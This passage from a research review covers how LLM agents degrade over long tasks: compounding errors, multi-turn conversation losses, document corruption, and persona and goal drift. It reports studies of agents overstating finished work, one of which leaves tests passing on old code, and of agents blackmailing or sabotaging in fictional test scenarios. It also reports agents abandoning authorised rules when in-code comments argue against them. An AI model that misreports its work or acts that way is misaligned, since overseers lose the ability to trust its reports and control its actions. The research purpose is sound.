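| With imitation only | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| With imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 13.8 |

The comparison leaves out the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best score, from a Tencent model, is still only about 4 points above GPT-5.1's score in the original study. Tencent researchers helped create the benchmark.

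Training nearly doubled the small model's score and brought it level with its much larger teacher. Most of the gain came from imitation. The team thinks this is because reinforcement learning needs a model that already meets most of a task's criteria some of the time, since otherwise the rewards carry little information. Imitating Kimi K3 gave a score of only 19.7%, even though Kimi K3 itself does better than Qwen3.8.

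Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the team chose documents to cover 16 of its 18 subject areas. Scores on CL-bench Life, which uses messier material, rose by about half as many points. But the model also improved on separate tests of instruction following and long documents, while its score on SimpleQA's factual questions hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the training taught the model to use its prompt without adding knowledge.

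None of the CL-bench studies compares a base model with its tuned version, so they don't show whether ordinary post-training helps or harms in-context learning. They also supply all the material in advance, whereas an agent has to learn from its own past attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests that kind of learning by having models play the same board game repeatedly.

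## Errors that build up over many steps and messages

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result. Its chance of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of completing about 69 steps, and one with $p = 0.999$ has the same chance of completing about 693. When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is roughly proportional to $1/(1-p)$, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. Most users want better than even odds, though, and at a success rate of 90% the more accurate agent can complete only about 105 steps.

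Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like slow progress, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Agents repair some of their mistakes, which lets them go further than the formula predicts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found 331 errors besides the one critical error in each run. The agents later repaired 205 of these, while 104 lasted until the end.

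Mistakes in early steps can also cause mistakes in later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, can remain in an agent's tables and notes, where the agent later treats it as correct. A model's past mistakes can also make it more likely to make errors at steps that don't depend on them.

### Planting errors in a running total

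Sinha and colleagues found this second effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

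Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. By the formula, that means an average accuracy of no more than about 95% per step. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

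The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the prompt was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. They kept the format and number of turns the same, chose what share of the answers would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Since the length is fixed, any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

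Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns, but they still showed self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

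One might expect this from a model trained to predict text. If many of the sums on a page are wrong, the next one is more likely to be wrong too. The model's past answers act like examples in a prompt, so a model that is better at picking up patterns from examples will also be better at picking up a pattern of errors. Sinha and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly. They also did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so the experiment can't show whether tuning weakens or strengthens the effect.

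### When reasoning helps

The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Outcome training may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so past mistakes were less likely to mislead the model.

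Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the share of errors rose. But their earlier reasoning had to stay in the prompt, because without it they stopped reasoning altogether. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of outcome training from the effect of deleting old reasoning.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

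Other remedies had mixed results:

- Telling the model to recheck its total in every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped considerably. It works here because the next total depends only on the last one, whereas many real tasks need information from much earlier.

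Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning matters outside this artificial task. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

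### One request spread over several messages

In the running-total task, each message contains everything the model needs for the next step, but real users often leave details out and add them later. To measure the effect of this, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into several short messages.

In one request, a user states that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long it will take to have 60. When the request is split across several messages, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then mentions Jay's sister, the hourly rate, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will probably give three hours, and then has to change that to five.

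GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The assistant could attempt an answer in every turn, and only its best attempt counted, so the scoring favored the split version. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of the 15 models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

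| Task | Original request | List in one message | Spread over messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading the request over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. Scores with the single-message list were 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Average losses were similar for strong and weak models, between 34% and 50%.

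Models that reason before answering did no better, with OpenAI's o3 losing 36% and DeepSeek-R1 losing 39%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of other models, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted. Reasoning may have helped more with the running total because that task required no guessing.

### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers ran every conversation ten times to find out whether models had become less able or just less consistent. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one request, they define

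$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is therefore the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Spreading a request over several messages lowered aptitude by about 16% on average and more than doubled unreliability, to around 50 points.

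The measures exaggerate the contrast because four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves a request in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the request in only five runs, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. A large drop in the success rate can therefore appear entirely as a rise in unreliability. Still, the high aptitude shows that the conversation left the models able to solve most of these requests some of the time.

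Laban and colleagues identify several behaviors that make conversations go wrong. Models attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer instead of starting again. They also write too much and give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between.

Making the models less random did not solve the problem. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it nearly always picks the most probable token. For GPT-4o, this cut unreliability to about 3 points when the whole request came in one message. In a conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

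The loss also depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not get worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, since new sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. The simulated users were unusually cooperative, because they always supplied all the information eventually and never changed their minds.

Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33% in a retest from early 2026. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

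### Restating the request or starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of reminding a model what the user has said. The user either restates everything in a final message or repeats all the earlier messages in each new one. The table gives average scores on the four tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
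| List in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Spread over messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Spread, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the request at the end recovered about half of the loss. The final message contained the same list that GPT-4o handled well in a fresh conversation, but it fixed only about 43% of the conversations that had failed. The earlier messages, including the model's own, were still hurting its performance. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), also reports that warning the model that the user might leave out details at first raised scores by only about 1%.

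They therefore advise users to start a new conversation with the whole request in one message. A user can ask the model to consolidate everything said so far, then paste the result into the new chat. The high scores for the single-message list suggest this will work if the summary is complete, though a model that has already made mistakes might add its own assumptions to it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that consolidating the conversation could close the whole gap for some systems that look up documents before answering. It also found that at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy without consolidation.

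Starting a new conversation puts the request in one place and also removes the model's earlier replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested only the removal of earlier replies, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

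Over 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set, the gain was 6.9 points. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain, 6.8 points, so the benefit came from removing the replies' content and not from shortening the prompt.

The harm was concentrated in a few replies. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the complete request, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation got about six attempts, so some would have improved by luck. Replacing replies helped more than luck would explain when compared with a control that left them unedited, but the control covered only Qwen3 14B.

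A model's own replies can therefore ruin a particular conversation, but on average they seem to explain only part of the loss. Having to piece together a request spread over several messages probably explains much of the rest. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise emphasises the difficulty of tracking what the user wants as it changes from message to message.

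### Training a model on its own best answers

Developers can also train models to handle split requests. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) did this in two stages with five tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model imitates conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details and answers only when it has them all. This teaches it to wait, but it tends to wait too long. The second stage uses self-distillation, which Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts. The teacher is a fixed copy of the original model, which reads the whole request as a single list. The model being trained reads the same request spread over several messages, with its own replies in between, and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities over the final answer.

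Before training, splitting the request across several messages lowered these models' mathematics scores by at least 31%. After training, they reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy, and their conversations used up to a third fewer tokens. With a little extra training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and calls to software tools.

In the second stage, the model had no teacher but itself, so it must already have had an ability that the conversation kept it from using. Ordinary post-training may be part of the cause. The researchers cite the argument that it encourages premature answers by rewarding each reply without regard to how the conversation turns out. That is plausible, but none of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version in conversation.

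### Damage to documents during delegated work

Errors can build up even if the model never sees its earlier replies. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a user asks a model for a series of edits and doesn't check the result after each one.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark pairs every edit with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers don't need to write reference answers. The benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including programming, recipes, crystallography and music notation.

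A full run has ten such pairs, or 20 edits. After each pair, a program extracts the important content and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. A model could get full marks by leaving the document unchanged, so the researchers also checked that models attempted the edits.

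| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

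Every edit took place in a new session, so the models could not have imitated mistakes in their past replies, and damage passed from one edit to the next only through the document. The damage also built up more slowly over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% with every pair of edits, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. The slowdown may be partly because the runs repeated some edits, and a passage that is already gone can't be lost again. But the decline did not stop, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100 edits.

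Most of the loss behind these averages came from a few large failures rather than gradual decline. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss. After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it, which a user is less likely to notice.

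Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Irrelevant files in the prompt lowered scores by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

Giving four of the models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, though GPT-5.4 lost only about 3. The edits required understanding the text, so a short program could seldom do the whole job, and the tools gave the models more to read. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* stresses that this was a basic set of tools and that the benchmark is a stress test. It also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work as they go, although the study did not test such checks.

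Python was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved the code almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. The researchers note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can check the result, which suggests that outcome training may have helped. But Python's highly structured form could also explain the result, and the study did not compare models with and without such training.

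The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer. The researchers suggest using the 52 fields as training environments, with rewards for preserving the document. The reward would also have to depend on the model making the requested edit, or the model could learn to leave the document unchanged.

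## Whether a trained character and an assigned goal hold over a long task

During a long task, a model may also lose the character its developers trained into it or stop pursuing the goal in its instructions. If style tuning reduces bluffing by making the model's character more careful and honest, that benefit will end if the model loses that character.

### From conversation to a tool loop

Maiya and colleagues tested how well their character-trained models stay in character when the conversation so far is out of character. They trained a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had written a response. They then gave each model a conversation in which the ordinary assistant had written the first answer, followed by the message "Tell me more."

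The metric was macro-F1, the average F1 over all characters, where a perfect score is 1. The three models scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after preference training alone. They scored between 0.86 and 0.95 after further training on their own reflections and conversations, so with that training they usually answered in character even after one out-of-character answer.

A forum post from May 2026, *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, tested ten of the characters outside the chat format. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then a task from a user. It called tools repeatedly, with simulated results, until it sent an email. The same classifier was then run on the body of the email.

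Macro-F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 in ordinary conversation but between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails, where guessing would score about 0.09. The character was still detectable in the emails, since the models scored near chance before character training, but it was much harder to recognise.

The classifier was trained on chat responses, so it might miss a character in an email that a human reader would notice. A follow-up experiment suggests this is not the main cause of the gap. When the author removed the agent material from the system prompt and asked the models only to draft the email, most of the gap disappeared. The tool loop therefore seems to weaken the character more than the email format does. However, the experiment measures the effect of a change in setting, not of time, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

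Better training data can help a trained character hold across this kind of gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional scenarios where an agent with tools could do so.

| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
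| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior and ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice data consisted only of conversations, yet it worked best and needed just 3 million tokens. Its quality mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written constitution, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. In related work, Anthropic found that training on simple one-turn conversations improved a model's behavior as an agent more when the model was also trained on documents about its specification.

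These models were larger than those in the forum post, and their training taught them values and reasons, while the forum post's models had mostly learned a way of speaking. Either difference could explain the better transfer.

### Moving away from the Assistant

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift in Llama 2 70B's default assistant persona within eight rounds of the model talking to itself.

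Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. They recorded the average internal state for each role and for the default assistant. The Assistant axis is the difference

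$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

where $\bar h_r$ is the average state for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of roles the model played convincingly. A state $h$ further along $v$ is more assistant-like.

Other models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

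The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so length was not the main cause. A request for a checklist kept the model near the assistant end, while a demand to describe its inner experience moved it away. Earlier turns matter indirectly, because they affect what the user writes next.

Distance from the assistant persona also predicted harmful answers in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role mattered too, since models playing a "demon" gave more harmful answers than models playing an "angel", even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

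The remedy, activation capping, stops the internal state from moving too far along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the state's position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula moves a state at 3 up to 5 and leaves a state at 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

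Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, 65% to 89% of the persona prompts produced harmful answers, so roughly three in ten would still succeed with it. The evidence on drift in long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama gradually began encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and the cap prevented this. Lu and colleagues did not test capping on long agent tasks or measure its effect on confabulation.

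### Tone after a long coding session

Fifteen turns of coding help is short compared with real agent work. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. The researchers copied the context at several points in a session and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the usual assistant manner, in which a model disclaims personal preferences. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session.

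In one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1's was close to zero. In a later extension with newer models, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of only 0.165, and even the gap's direction varied across five judge models. Simple word counts, however, showed a shift towards stated preferences. The models were reading other agents' transcripts, so the study does not show how each would change over its own work.

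The gap was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then shrank slightly. Unrelated and shuffled sessions had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from reading any real working transcript rather than from the persona gradually wearing away. Compaction, in which the software summarises old context to save space, made almost no difference.

After the long session, four Claude models more often broke an instruction to output a single command and nothing else, and several other companies' models wrote much longer answers. These changes matter more than a model naming Python as its favorite language, which does no harm. A reminder of about 78 tokens, with one example of the right format, restored the usual manner in nearly all models. On other strict formats, a reminder that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so repeating almost any clear instruction may help.

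Sometimes a model loses its assigned persona because the software drops the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that several agent programs have failed to reload the system prompt when a user resumes a session. The old conversation still shows the persona, but the context no longer includes the instruction that established it.

### Holding a goal under pressure

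The system prompt usually contains the agent's goal as well. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how firmly agents keep such a goal. An agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. No stock serves both goals. Every quarter, the agent reads news and emails, some of which contain arguments for the other goal, and then buys and sells stocks.

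Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody applies pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share when somebody does. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the profit goal was stated plainly, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and two of the strongest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Adding a firm reminder to pursue only that goal greatly reduced drift in every model. Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty caused more drift than blunt demands, so the trained character made the agent more susceptible to pressure.

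In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens, though it occasionally failed to sell some of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. However, all these runs used the firm reminder, and Claude had drifted badly without one.

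To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behavior, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copied the random strings would make no trades, which would give it the maximum drift score even if it hadn't adopted a rival goal.

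### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. When the prompt was clear, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini kept buying the wrong stocks. The reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. When the earlier agent had also gone through a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

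Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, but it could also be poor execution. GPT-5 mini made the same kind of mistake when the prompt was less explicit, and stopped making it when the instructions clearly covered existing holdings.

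In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually adopted the new goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude usually kept pursuing the old one, because their own consistent record outweighed their current instructions.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3 had notable trouble recovering after it took over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure. The agent can reorder a queue at any step, whereas a portfolio keeps its old contents until the agent sells them. The effect of inherited drift may therefore depend on how much the agent has to undo.

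### Rules that conflict with trained values

A trained character can pull an agent away from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing rule that favored one value over another. In one case, the rule required the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check, while comments in the code contained arguments for a fresh security check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth step. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, the model showed little drift.

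GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in a test that set privacy against usefulness. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite asymmetry, and stopped anonymising user data when comments argued that the full records were more useful. The study covers three pairs of values, with ten runs per condition. A developer might welcome an agent's reluctance to weaken security, but it also lets anyone who can add comments to the code override an authorised rule by inventing a security concern.

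Developers often check for drift only when the agent signals that it has finished. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that much of the work may be wasted by then, and uses reinforcement learning to train a separate agent to detect and correct drift during the task.

### Reports that overstate success

An agent can keep its persona and goal and still give a false account of its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that this is common on large tasks that are hard to check. He draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

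In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model answered that it had not.

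Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that graders can't check well. Suppose an honest report of unfinished work earns partial credit $h$. A report that claims success earns 1 if the grader misses the gap and 0 if the grader finds it, which happens with probability $d$. Overstating then earns more on average whenever

$$1 - d > h$$

If honest partial work scores 0.4, overstating it scores higher on average unless the grader finds at least 60% of the gaps. A program that tests every requirement would find nearly all of them, but a person or model reading a long research report may not.

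The models Greenblatt describes had been through character training, which teaches honesty, and still overstated their results. This shows that the training was not sufficient to prevent overstatement, but without a comparison model that lacked it, nobody can tell how much it helped. Greenblatt also acknowledges that these tasks were unusually hard and that some failures may reflect limited ability.

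*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents commonly give misleading accounts of incomplete work. It also explains how this could happen even if training never rewarded a false report. If training tasks are so easy that a model always does what it reports, the reward never distinguishes finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. Developers would then need to train on tasks the model can't complete and reward it for admitting this.

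Some false reports may be honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 false claims, 69% of its total, as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent was asked to replace text boxes for domain names with dropdown menus. It changed the main form, checked that the program still built, and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had text boxes. The agent may have overlooked them, an error that an honest character would not prevent but a more thorough one might.

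The strongest evidence that developers can reduce false reports comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to character training. Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence that a well-taught character can shape an agent's conduct, but their main scenarios tested blackmail and sabotage, which are far more obviously wrong than failing to report a gap in the work.

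The improvement has not reached all kinds of work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the system card's account of 886 sessions of everyday use at Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 sometimes stated guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. This fits Greenblatt's forecast. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like those in the post, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the result.

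## Agents that write notes to themselves

Agents also often write notes about their work to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Nobody checks these notes, unlike most examples that a person puts in a prompt, so the agent can learn something false from them.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced an early version of the method, which works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task.
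2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of program tests or another call to a language model.
3. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The task starts again from the beginning, with the last one to three notes in the prompt.

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. Using GPT-3, the note-writing agent completed 130 of 134 tasks there over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

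In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on the first desk and picked up the mug, then walked to a second desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its note, it blamed itself for looking for the mug before the lamp and recorded that the lamp was on the first desk. The diagnosis was doubtful, since the agent had been standing beside the lamp when it took the mug, but the correct location was enough for the next attempt to succeed.

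How much the notes help depends on the evidence behind them. On 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without the method and 68% with it. When it wrote notes without running tests, its score fell to 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and damaged some of them. Running tests without writing notes left the score at 60%. The method did not help with online shopping tasks or with a weaker model, StarChat. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

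### Wrong notes that repeat

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false notes in existing Reflexion logs, in which gpt-3.5-turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 household tasks. In 50 of the tasks, the agent had written at least one note. For each of these they calculated a reflection repetition rate:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{\, i \geq 2 : \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \geq 0.85 \text{ for some } j < i \,\}\right|}{n-1}$$

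Here $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the agent's notes on one task, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how much wording two notes share, from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five notes and three of the last four nearly copy an earlier note, the rate is 0.75.

Dixit and colleagues call a rate of at least 0.5 frozen memory, and 16 of the 50 tasks reached it. Those 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others. Part of that difference comes from how the rate is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one note has no chance to repeat itself.

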